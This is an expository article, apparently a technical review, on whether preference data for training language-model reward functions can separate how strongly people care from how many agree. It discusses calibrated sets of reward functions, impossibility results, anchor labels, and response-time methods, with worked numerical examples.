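With one function per rater, calibration would be perfect, but the set would be enormous. For a single prompt with m possible responses, Carathéodory's theorem, a classical result in geometry, guarantees that m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough to match every rate exactly, which is 46 functions for ten responses. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can find these functions in general, unless P = NP, even if the developer knows every true agreement rate. A fast algorithm for this task would also determine which tables of rates some population of consistent rankers could produce. That would make it possible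 to quickly order the players in a tournament so that as few results as possible contradict the order, which is known to be a hard problem.

Approximate calibration takes far fewer functions. For any mean squared error ε, some set of about 1/(4ε) functions achieves it. To see why, suppose we draw k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a fraction p of raters prefer A, the number of functions that score A higher follows a binomial distribution, so the predicted rate has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average, so a set that meets this bound exists. With 25 functions, the typical miss can be held to 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and with eight, to 18 points. The bound doesn't depend on the number of raters or responses. It assumes that each rater has a complete reward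 function, which no one can observe, so it proves that a small set exists without showing how to find it.

Another theorem addresses the problem that a set could match the overall rates while including a function that nearly everybody would find repugnant. The paper measures each function's disagreement, the chance that the function and a random rater differ on a random pair, and calls the function an outlier if its disagreement exceeds β times the lowest achievable disagreement plus (β + 1)√ε. For β of 2 or more, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and a developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration.

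The guarantee rules out almost nothing on a population as divided as MultiPref's. The average majority there is 63%, so even a function that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. At β = 2 the theorem limits outliers to 100% of the weight, and at β = 3 the outlier threshold is above 100%, which no function can exceed. The guarantee does rule out something on the paper's dataset with the most agreement, where majorities average 84%, but only for sets of functions far more accurate than a set of eight is guaranteed to be.

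### Training a set one function at a time

Halpern and his co-authors avoid the hard problem by training the functions in sequence. They train the first on soft labels with a squared-error loss and each later one on what the set so far gets wrong. After each addition, they reset all the weights to minimize training error.

On a pair where 60% of raters prefer A to B, the first function ranks A higher, so the set predicts that 100% of raters prefer A. This leaves an error of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second function's output must lie between 0 and 1, so the closest it can get to −0.4 is 0, which pushes it towards B. Weighting the two functions 0.6 and 0.4 then matches the raters' split exactly. The procedure fits each new function mainly to the pairs where the set's predictions are furthest from the raters' preferences.

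They trained sets of eight reward functions, all starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM (where reward models act as the annotators) and a Reddit summarisation dataset. They measured squared error against the observed vote shares on held-out prompts. Even a perfect set would have some error, because a handful of votes gives a noisy estimate of the true rate. With four raters and a true rate of 60%, this noise contributes 0.06. Sets of two to four functions beat the best score any single function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six.

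That comparison favours the sets because it treats a single reward function as a hard vote. On a 60% pair, a function that picks A predicts 100% and has an error of 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.405 predicts 60% and has no error. The experiment doesn't include the predicted rates of a single model trained on soft labels, so it can't show that a set predicts agreement better than one well-calibrated margin. It does show that a few functions cover the range of opinion better than one policy that always follows the majority, which is closer to the paper's aim.

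In a further test on 50 new prompts with 100 generated responses each, the functions ranked the responses differently, especially on the datasets other than Reddit. But badly trained functions would also rank responses differently, so low correlation between them is weak evidence that they represent different points of view.

Users also wouldn't see the votes directly. A developer trains a separate language model on each function, and each model chooses responses with a probability that depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. Suppose a function with a weight of 0.6 favours A and one with a weight of 0.4 favours B, each by a margin of 0.5. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, and training keeps it close to the original with a penalty of strength 1, the first model picks A over B 62% of the time and the second 38%. A mixture of the two picks A 52%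 of the time, although the set of functions is perfectly calibrated at 60%. The paper's definition matches the behaviour of the trained models only when the penalty is very weak.

### A spread can have several causes

When a reward model gives a response an average reward and a wide spread, the developer can't tell from the spread alone what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noise in a person's choices as a kind of hidden context, alongside differences between people and differences between instructions, and any of these could produce a wide spread. A distributional model trained on pooled choices can't distinguish the undecided population from the divided one in the first section any better than an ordinary reward model can.

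Padmakumar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why raters disagree: some prompts have several good answers, and some pairs of responses are hard to tell apart. If raters disagree about two poems, they have different tastes, and a developer might want to offer variety. If they disagree about two proofs of the same theorem, one with a subtle gap, it may only mean that half of them missed the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in a response contributed to 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so some of the spread in reward that a model learns from those ratings comes from the difficulty of telling responses apart. A developer who interprets that spread as a difference in values would mistake an error in a proof for a matter of opinion.

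Collecting several ratings per pair, with ties and stated strengths, helps distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one that people strongly disagree on. These ratings don't distinguish firm disagreement from confident mistakes, however. Sets of reward functions don't either, because the training procedure fits a new function to any systematic departure from the set's predictions, whatever caused it.

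### A distribution still needs a decision rule

A chatbot has to give one answer, so someone must decide how to turn a distribution of rewards into a choice. The 0.01-quantile rule worked on jailbreaks because the disagreement there was about harm, which called for caution. But length was the most common cause of disagreement in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, and a cautious rule applied to length favours whatever the fewest people dislike. In creative writing, the same rule would steer the chatbot away from any poem that some readers dislike intensely, however much others love it.

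The rule can also go wrong on the example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use to motivate their work. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The Borda count follows the majority preference and leaves the information out, although including it would raise average utility by 1.92.

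If every user's utility is 0 without the information, the lowest utility is 0 without it and −0.1 with it, so the cautious 0.01-quantile rule also leaves the information out. If we then lower all of the low-income users' utilities by 10, they are at −10 without the information and 0 with it. The lowest utility is now −10 without it and −0.1 with it, so the rule includes it. None of the users would choose differently, because adding a constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change her preferences. The rule's choice therefore depends on where each person's zero is, which we can't infer from people's choices. Expected utility avoids this problem because a constant added to every response's utility cancels out when we take the difference between two responses.

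Zhang and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a developer flags the divided cases and removes them or handles them separately, without deciding who is right. They tested this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts on which a language model judges the responses. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the classifier predicted the responses would be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request that others refused, and in another eight the prompt was ambiguous. The judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. In five of the six ambiguous cases where a chatbot asked for clarification, that response lost. They recommend limiting general benchmarks to cases on which people agree. The equivalent for reward models is to train only on the agreed pairs, but the chatbot's behaviour on divided cases then depends on how the network generalises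 from the agreed ones.

A set of reward functions gives the developer a choice among models, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* lists three ways to use them. The system can query every model and show the user several answers, or merge them into one. It can pick the model that best fits a preference the user has declared. Or it can draw a model at random in proportion to the weights, so that the mix of answers across many users resembles the mix of opinion. (On highly contested questions, the paper adds, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any of these.)

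For the Pell Grant, the choice among the three methods determines which students learn about the money. Suppose one reward function with a weight of 0.2 represents low-income students. Showing several answers informs everyone, but makes the response slightly worse for most users. Matching the model to a declared preference informs the students who know enough to ask. Drawing a function at random informs one user in five regardless of income, so four in five of the students who need the information don't see it, even though the set is perfectly calibrated.

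## Whether comparison data can tell intensity from agreement

One chatbot user asks for a caption for a holiday photo, and another asks whether a clause in her lease lets the landlord raise the rent. On each prompt, 70% of raters pick response A over response B. For the caption, the utility difference is 0.85 and the noise is 1. For the lease, the utility difference is ten times as large, but so is the noise, because the clause is hard to interpret. Dividing the utility difference by the noise gives a margin of 0.85 for both prompts.

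No training method could have given the lease the larger margin, because the two sets of labels look the same. Doubling every utility and halving the scale changes neither the margin nor the probability of any label, since a margin is the scale times the utility difference.

A single unknown scale factor for the whole dataset would do little harm, since all margins would share the same unit. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise differ from prompt to prompt, and point out that each prompt then has its own free factor. Raters never compare a caption with an answer about a lease, so the labels don't show how the units for those two prompts are related. The problem may well be worst on hard questions, where raters are noisy and a wrong answer can be harmful.

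### Two populations with the same labels

Noise isn't the only obstacle. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their impossibility result (Theorem 3.4) with raters who never waver. Everyone values response a at 0, and half the raters value response b differently from the other half:

| | b's value to one half | b's value to the other half | Average value of b | Share who prefer b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
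| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The expected utility of b is higher than that of a in the first population and lower in the second. A deterministic algorithm that learns from pooled comparisons receives the same 50–50 labels from both, however much data it has. It must therefore return the same scores for both, so it gets at least one population wrong. If it scores a and b equally, it gets both wrong.

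The even split keeps the proof short, but a large majority doesn't help much. If 90% of raters gain 1 from b and the other 10% lose some amount x, b has the higher average only when x is below 9, and we can't learn x from the labels. We can tell which response has the higher average only when the raters are unanimous. Recording who gave which label wouldn't help either, because each rater has shown only which response she prefers.

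Information about intensity is therefore lost mainly when a rater turns two utilities into one choice, rather than when the data are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if raters reported their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled reports would converge to expected utility. In the first population, the reports for b are 3 and −1, and the value that minimizes squared error is their average, 1.

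### Many populations behind the same rates

Pooled rates also don't show how raters rank the responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al.) notes that, without rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same pairwise rates.

A developer might settle for a crude measure of intensity that gives a response extra credit for being a rater's favourite, but agreement rates aren't enough to calculate even this. Suppose a response earns 3 points from each rater who ranks it first, 1 point for second place and none for third. In both of the previous section's populations, every pair splits 50–50, yet response B averages 1 point in the population where it is nobody's favourite and 1.5 in the one where it is the favourite of half the raters.

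Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens with every rule that awards points by rank, except the Borda count, whose points rise in equal steps. A few rules of another kind, such as counting how many rivals a response beats by majority, also need only the pairwise rates, but they ignore strength.

### When agreement gives the right order

The impossibility theorem says that some populations defeat every algorithm, and many real ones may be harmless. Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which an ordinary reward model orders responses by expected utility. Split each rater's utility for a response into the response's average and her personal deviation from it. The deviations must have the same distribution for every response, and her deviation on one response must be independent of her deviation on another. (A technical requirement is that small differences between two deviations can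 occur in either direction.)

Suppose response a averages 5, response b averages 4, and deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for both. Then 64% of raters prefer a. a also beats any third response c more often than b does, because a has the same spread around a higher average. So a has the higher Borda count, and the reward model ranks it above b.

The condition guarantees only the order. If deviations are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, two of them differ by at most 2, so a response that is better by 3 on average wins every comparison, and so does one that is better by 30. Both margins grow without limit in the same way.

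The condition is also least plausible where intensity matters most. In the Pell Grant example, everyone is indifferent to the response without the information, while the response with it is worth a lot to a minority and slightly annoys the rest. Opinions of a divisive response vary more than opinions of a bland one. The condition isn't strictly necessary, however. Two copies of a provocative essay, one with a typo, violate independence because a reader's opinions of the two are almost the same, yet agreement still orders the copies correctly.

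Pooled data can sometimes show that the condition fails. If it holds and a majority prefers a to b, then a has the higher average and must beat any third response at least as often as b does. In the three-response example from the first section, 60% preferred a to b and 90% preferred b to c, but only 60% preferred a to c, when the condition requires at least 90%. The data can never confirm the condition, because stretching any rater's utilities while keeping her ranking changes the averages but leaves every label the same.

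### Asking the same rater twice

Several kinds of extra data would each remove a different part of the ambiguity. The cheapest comes from showing a rater the same pair twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answer.

Suppose raters judge the same pair twice and pick A 60% of the time overall. If every rater has a 60% chance of picking A each time, 36% will pick it twice (0.6 × 0.6). If 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B, 60% will pick A twice. The share who pick A twice minus the square of the overall share equals the variance, across raters, of their individual chances of picking A. If 48% pick A twice, the variance is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, half of its maximum of 0.24, so the raters fall between these two cases.

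Repeating questions separates noise from disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much people care. In the first section's divided population, both camps had equal stakes, while in the lopsided one the minority had five times as much to lose as the majority. Repetition gives the same result for both populations.

If one rater compares the same pairs many times, her choices give some evidence of how strong her preferences are. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1 and 3. Assuming her judgments are equally noisy on both pairs, the second difference is about three times as large to her. The method fails when she always makes the same choice, which is most likely for the strong preferences that supporters of intensity most want to measure.

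### Knowing who the raters are

A developer who records rater identities can estimate a scale for each person. In a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, the chance that rater h picks A is

P(h picks A) = σ(k(h) × (u(A) − u(B)))

where k(h) is her scale. The model treats the scales as draws from one distribution, which keeps the estimate for a rater with few labels close to the average. Suppose Ana and Ben label many pairs of the same kind. Ana picks the better response 95% of the time and Ben 73%, so Ana's scale is three times Ben's. A developer can then treat Ana's vote as stronger evidence about which response is better, which is useful for filtering out careless work.

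She can't conclude that Ana is three times as careful, because Ana might be just as noisy as Ben but care three times as much about the difference. If each rater also has her own utilities, the model estimates only the products k(h) × u(h, A). Averaging these products over raters and calling the result expected utility would give extra influence to consistent people and too little to someone who has a lot at stake but answers erratically. One could instead rescale everybody's utilities to the same spread, but that assumes everybody cares equally.

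Economists meet the same problem when they study choices such as which train a commuter takes. Suppose a model of one commuter's choices has a coefficient of −0.1 per minute of travel and −0.5 per pound of fare. The ratio is 0.2 pounds a minute, so she would pay £12 to save an hour. A second commuter, with coefficients of −0.2 and −1.0, would also pay £12, and he is either twice as sensitive to both time and money or half as noisy in his choices. A third, with −0.2 and −0.5, would pay £24. Rescaling the first commuter's coefficients cannot produce the third's, so their tastes differ.

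Discrete-choice data can separate differences in taste, which change the ratios of coefficients, from differences in scale, which multiply all coefficients by the same factor. But they can't separate a person's scale from how much she cares overall. Models that let both taste and scale vary between people have the same limit, because a difference in scale still raises or lowers all of a person's coefficients together.

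The ratios suggest measuring intensity in a common unit, such as waiting time. A developer could ask whether a user would still choose response A if it took 30 seconds longer to arrive, and vary the delay. One user might wait 5 seconds for the better answer about her lease and another two minutes, a difference that plain choices would not reveal. The measure has its own bias, because waiting a minute is a greater burden for a busy person than for an idle one.

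### Several linked pairs for one prompt

Linked comparisons help to answer a question that distributional models leave open. These models learn a mean and a spread for each response, but Fang and colleagues prove that choices don't determine these numbers. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choice rates unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

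When a prompt has few responses, fixing a zero and a unit by convention isn't enough to determine how much people disagree about each one. In the previous section's example, A and B both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, and C has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Changing the standard deviations of A, B and C to 0.1, 2.96 and 0.7, or to 0.7, 3.04 and 0.1, leaves every pairwise preference rate unchanged. The comparisons establish that opinion on B varies widely, but not whether people disagree more about A or about C.

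Counting the unknowns shows why. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 agreement rates, and once the zero and the unit are fixed, there are 2n − 2 means and standard deviations to find. Three responses give three rates for four unknowns, and four give six rates for six unknowns. In this example, adding a fourth response that raters compare with each of the other three determines all the spreads, provided that the rewards are independent and normally distributed. The unit is still chosen separately for each prompt, so a spread on the lease question can't be compared with one on the captions.

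### Margins as a measuring rod

To fix the unit, a developer has to bring in a quantity whose size she already knows. Khorasani and colleagues study the case where that quantity is a margin. Their method is a version of direct preference optimization, in which the reward gap comes from how much more likely training has made one response than the other. Each comparison gets a score:

score = (reward gap − margin) / noise

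The margin depends on the strength that the raters stated, and all comparisons on one prompt share the same noise.

With no margin, doubling both the reward gaps and the noise changes nothing. With margins, the scores determine the noise and all the reward gaps if and only if the margins cannot all be written as differences between fixed numbers, one assigned to each response (Theorem 4.1).

In an invented example, the true gaps are 2 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 3 for a over c, and the noise is 2.

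| Comparison | Reward gap | Margin, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Margin, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a over c | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps, because the gap of a over c is the sum of the other two. In case 1 the margins leave −(1 + 1 − 1)/noise, which must equal the observed −0.5, so the noise is 2. Each gap then follows from its score. For example, the gap of a over b is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.

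In case 2 the margins also cancel, because assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c reproduces them. A noise of 4 with gaps of 3, 1 and 4 would give the same three scores, so the noise remains unknown. Margins that add up like true distances therefore don't help determine the noise.

Using two different margins on a single pair also separates the gap from the noise. Suppose a developer knows that 73% of raters' impressions put A ahead by more than 1, and that 27% put it ahead by more than 3. The scores are 1 and −1. Raising the margin by 2 lowers the score by 2, so the noise is 1 and the gap is 2.

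The theorem has two limits, and Khorasani and colleagues are clear about the first. It takes the scores as given, whereas a developer has labels such as "much better" and must estimate the scores from them. It also assumes that the margins are in fixed units of reward, so that "much better" stands for the same utility difference on every comparison for the prompt. If raters use "much better" for a difference that stands out clearly from their own uncertainty, the margin is in units of noise. The score is then gap/noise − margin, and doubling the gap and the noise has no effect again. Khorasani and colleagues found that a held-out rater agreed with the others more often when the others had stated stronger preferences, but they acknowledge that this fits both interpretations. (What raters mean by such words is the subject of the next section.)

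### What preference datasets contain

Most current data don't allow the calculation. A prompt with one pair of responses and one strength label can't satisfy the condition in Theorem 4.1. Khorasani and colleagues counted the prompts that could satisfy it among their training comparisons, after removing ties.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with one distinct pair of responses | 6,764 | 22,112 |
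| Prompts that meet the margin condition | 0 | 12 |

The 12 HelpSteer3 prompts are about one in 1,900. In 11 of them, the same pair appears with different strengths, and in the other, the comparisons form a loop like the triangle above. The counts leave out a few records that compare a response with itself. They also come from the training files, which have one combined label per comparison, so they don't reflect what one could learn from individual raters' judgments.

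Because each prompt has so little data, Khorasani and colleagues train one small network to predict the noise from features of the prompt. They keep its output between 0.5 and 2 and its geometric mean at 1. They don't claim that the output measures raters' noise, and two of their calculations give good reason for caution. In the first, two prompts have identical evidence, yet the fit is better when their noise values differ. In the second, two prompts have the same margins and average response length, but response lengths vary more on one. The fit assigns that prompt more noise unless the developer first adjusts for length.

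The learned noise did seem to be useful. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with it beat one trained with constant noise 57.7% of the time, as judged by a reward model. This is evidence for the training method, but it isn't evidence that the network had separated noise from intensity.

### Anchor labels on single responses

Fang and colleagues avoid the need for linked pairs by adding anchor labels, which record whether an individual response's utility exceeds a fixed threshold. They use two thresholds, roughly "acceptable" and "excellent", and prove that when utilities are normally distributed, the rates at which they exceed each threshold determine their mean and standard deviation.

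Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0, the threshold for "excellent" is 1, and raters' scores for each response follow a bell curve. If 84% of raters find a response acceptable and 16% find it excellent, the thresholds are one standard deviation below and one above the mean. The thresholds are 1 apart, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the rates for another response are 69% and 31%, the thresholds are only half a standard deviation from the mean, so the mean is again 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both values, since a mean and standard deviation of 1 would also make 84% of raters find the first response acceptable.

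Anchors can separate the two populations in the proof of Theorem 3.4. With thresholds at −2 and 2, half of the first population rates b above the upper threshold, and nobody in the second does. But with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, the two populations give identical anchor labels, because −1 and −3 are both below the lower threshold and 1 and 3 are both above the upper one. Similarly, Fang and colleagues note that thresholds too close together give nearly the same information twice, while extreme ones produce almost no variation in the labels. Anchors also fix the unit only if all raters mean the same thing by "excellent".

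Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and spreads converge to the true ones as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the preference and anchor datasets. The guarantee is weak in practice because the rate slows as the number of features grows. Under their mildest whole-number smoothness assumption, halving the error bound with ten features would take about 4,000 times as many labels, and a language model computes thousands of features.

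The experiments compared ordinary Bradley–Terry models, a mean-and-variance model without anchors, and mean-and-variance models with anchors. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a second benchmark for reward models.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
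| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Anchors clearly helped on RewardBench and made little difference on PPE-P. They also weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and spreads. In a simulation with known values, the anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads, unlike models trained on preferences alone.

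The gains on real data may have little to do with separating the mean from the spread. The anchor labels came from strong reward models and AI judges, so they gave the small model extra information about which responses are good. The main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model that received the same information. A single judge's verdict also doesn't show how much people disagree about a response. HelpSteer2 has helpfulness ratings from several people for each response, which could serve as human anchors, but the three anchored models that Fang and colleagues describe all took their labels from other models.

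## What strength ratings and response times measure

Comparisons alone can't separate intensity from agreement, so a developer needs another signal from the raters. Two that are easy to collect are a rating of how strongly they prefer a response and the time they took to choose, which the annotation software can record. A measure of intensity has to vary with how much people care, even when the agreement rate stays the same. For example, raters picked the same response 70% of the time for both the photo caption and the lease clause, but the measure should be higher for the lease.

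### Why a quick choice may be a strong one

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares A with B, evidence accumulates in her mind as a running total. The total starts at 0 and fluctuates randomly, but on average it moves towards A at a speed v, which stands for her utility difference between the two. She picks A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. This gives

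P(picks A) = σ(2bv)

mean time = (b / v) × tanh(bv), where tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 2bv, and the second follows from it. At the moment of decision, the average total is v times the mean time. It is also b times the chance of A minus b times the chance of B, which equals b × tanh(bv). Dividing by v gives the mean time. With a threshold of 1 and an arbitrary unit of time:

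| Utility difference | Chance of picking A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices barely change but the response time halves. Response times could therefore carry information about strong preferences where choices no longer do. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments that support the basic pattern, in which people choose faster between foods when they clearly prefer one and think longer about gambles when they are close to indifferent.

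Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the model to estimate average utility from anonymous raters. Suppose the lopsided population from the first section decides this way, with a threshold of 1. The 60% who gain 1 from A pick it 88% of the time, and the 40% who lose 5 almost never pick it. A gets 53% of the votes, even though its average utility is 1.4 lower than B's. But votes for B take 0.29 time units on average, compared with 0.76 for votes for A.

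Their estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. At a threshold of 1, the weight is 4 for a choice made after 0.2 time units, 1 after 0.5, and near 0 after 2. They prove that these products average out to each rater's v, so averaging over all raters gives the average utility difference, even if each rater answers only once. The impossibility theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers choices without times. In simulations, the estimator's error kept falling as data accumulated, while the Bradley–Terry error levelled off.

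A test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. It compared the direction of the estimated preferences with a target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimator with response times reached 0.998, and Bradley–Terry levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are close to perfect, and the target was itself an average of estimates made from each person's choices, so the test can't show that response times capture an intensity that choices miss.

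### What else affects the time

Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one threshold, but acknowledge that caution may vary in practice. A rater with a threshold of 2 and a utility difference of 1 takes 1.93 time units on average, while an indifferent rater with a threshold of 1 takes 1 unit. The estimator would treat the careful rater's preferences as weak.

A deeper problem is that the model sets the random fluctuations, or noise, to the same size for everybody. If the utility difference, the noise and the threshold are all ten times as large, the choices and response times stay the same. Suppose the lease question matters ten times as much to a rater as the caption, but is also ten times as noisy, and she waits for ten times as much evidence before answering. She will take equally long over both. Response times can separate a rater's caution from her preference, but they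 measure that preference only relative to her noise.

When people compare chatbot responses, reading time may hide the other influences on response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) splits the recorded time into the time spent deciding and the time a person needs to take in the question. A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, and may then decide in seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues list further confounds, including fatigue, boredom, experience and pay. In some studies, people also took longer when they valued both options highly and found them hard to trade off, so a slow answer can come from someone who cares a great deal.

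### Ranking one rater's preferences by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to cope with these confounds by comparing times only within a group, such as one rater's answers. Within each group, the method sorts the pairs from the quickest choice to the slowest and adds a dummy pair at the end, with a margin fixed at 0. It then trains the reward model to reproduce the order, using the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing the top item first, then the next from those that remain. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the chosen over the rejected response in two pairs, and the rater decided faster on the first, the loss is

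loss = −log( e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂ + 1) ) − log( e^m₂ / (e^m₂ + 1) )

The 1 in each denominator comes from the dummy, since e⁰ = 1. Margins of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.72. Margins of 1 and 2 predict both choices equally well but put the strengths in the wrong order, so the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases. In a group with one pair, only the last term remains, which is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(m). A developer can therefore mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

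The method uses only the order of the response times, so it requires only that stronger preferences be quicker. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a pair with margin m₁ ranks above a pair with margin m₂ with probability σ(m₁ − m₂). A margin difference of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that the pair with the larger margin ranks as the stronger preference. The difference measures how consistently one preference ranks above the other, not how much stronger it is.

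Grouping by rater also removes information needed to add up intensities across people. If one rater cares five times as much as another about every pair, the two can still have identical rankings. A ranking can show only that a rater cares more about one pair than about her other pairs.

### Simulated raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on made-up items with known utilities, which a randomly generated function had assigned. Simulated raters, in five groups that differed in speed, compared 50 pairs of these items. One simulation had no noise, another had noisy choices and response times, and a third generated both from the drift-diffusion model. To measure how well a model learned preference strength, they correlated the sizes of its margins with the sizes of the true utility differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the model learned nothing about strength.

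| Simulated data | Strength correlation, Bradley–Terry | Strength correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

The correlations are averages over 100 runs. Shuffling the response times lowered the correlation to between 0.23 and 0.27, so the gain came from the times. Ranking all five groups in one list gave 0.33 to 0.42, which was worse than ignoring the times. The gain was smallest in the drift-diffusion simulation, the one with the most support from psychology.

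In all three simulations, every rater has the same utility function, so a larger utility difference means both more agreement and more intensity. In the two noisy simulations, the log-odds of the choices are proportional to the utility differences. A Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data would also learn the strengths. The simulations show that response times can replace some of the missing labels (ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data), but not that they can separate agreement from intensity, because the two always rise and fall together here.

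### Thirty runs on MultiPref

The test on real preferences used MultiPref, which also records how long each of the four raters spent on a pair. Kaufmann and colleagues built reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained them on one randomly chosen rater's choice for each pair. They ranked the pairs by each of three signals and repeated the experiment 30 times with different data splits. The scores below are percentages on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

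| Signal for the ranking | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Using agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response time did no better than a random order.

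The likely reason is that the response times in MultiPref include the time raters spent stating the strength of their preference, rating each response on several qualities and writing a justification. For a typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text and only −0.08 with the agreement among the four raters. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement was −0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that time is a weak signal of strength in these data, but they use agreement as a stand-in for the unknown true strength. Response time could correlate weakly with agreement even if it measured only intensity. The poor benchmark scores are better evidence that it was of little use here.

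The agreement signal mixes consensus with stated strength, so its success is harder to interpret than its name suggests. Each clear preference counts as 1, each slight one as 0.5 and each tie as 0, with opposite signs for the two responses, and the signal is the absolute value of the average. Four slight votes for A score 0.5, and so do three clear votes for A and one clear vote for B. When Kaufmann and colleagues changed the weight of slight votes to 0.25 or 0.75, the results hardly changed, which suggests that the signal's success depends mostly on which response annotators preferred. They didn't try a weight of 1, which would have counted slight and clear votes equally.

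This signal also draws on four times as many judgments as the others. It can take nine values, while a stated strength has two. A third of the pairs in the stated-strength condition had no partner of the other strength to rank against, so the method treated them as ordinary comparisons. The four votes also indicate which of the sampled choices are likely to be mistakes. That would help even a developer who only wanted the model to pick the right winner, which is mainly what both benchmarks test. The result is good evidence that three more votes are more useful than one rater's stated strength, but weak evidence about which signal is closer to intensity.

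Using the same scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss gained only 0.5 points on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.314), so the ranking loss itself seems to matter. It may help partly by limiting overfitting. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a random order beat the Bradley–Terry model (72.2% against 70.9%), and a Bradley–Terry model that stopped training one pass earlier reached 74.2%.

Real datasets lack true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting a Bradley–Terry model trained on the whole dataset when measuring strength. That model's margins reflect annotator agreement, so a model trained on less data would get a perfect score for learning agreement.

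### Checking stated strength against another rater

Khorasani and colleagues also tested, in September 2026, whether stated strength predicts another rater's preference. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, where raters score a pair from −3 to 3, excluding 0. For each pair, they held out one rating and kept the case only if all the remaining raters preferred the same response. They then averaged those raters' stated strengths and checked whether the held-out rater agreed with them.

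| Average strength stated by the other raters | Held-out ratings | Held-out rater agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

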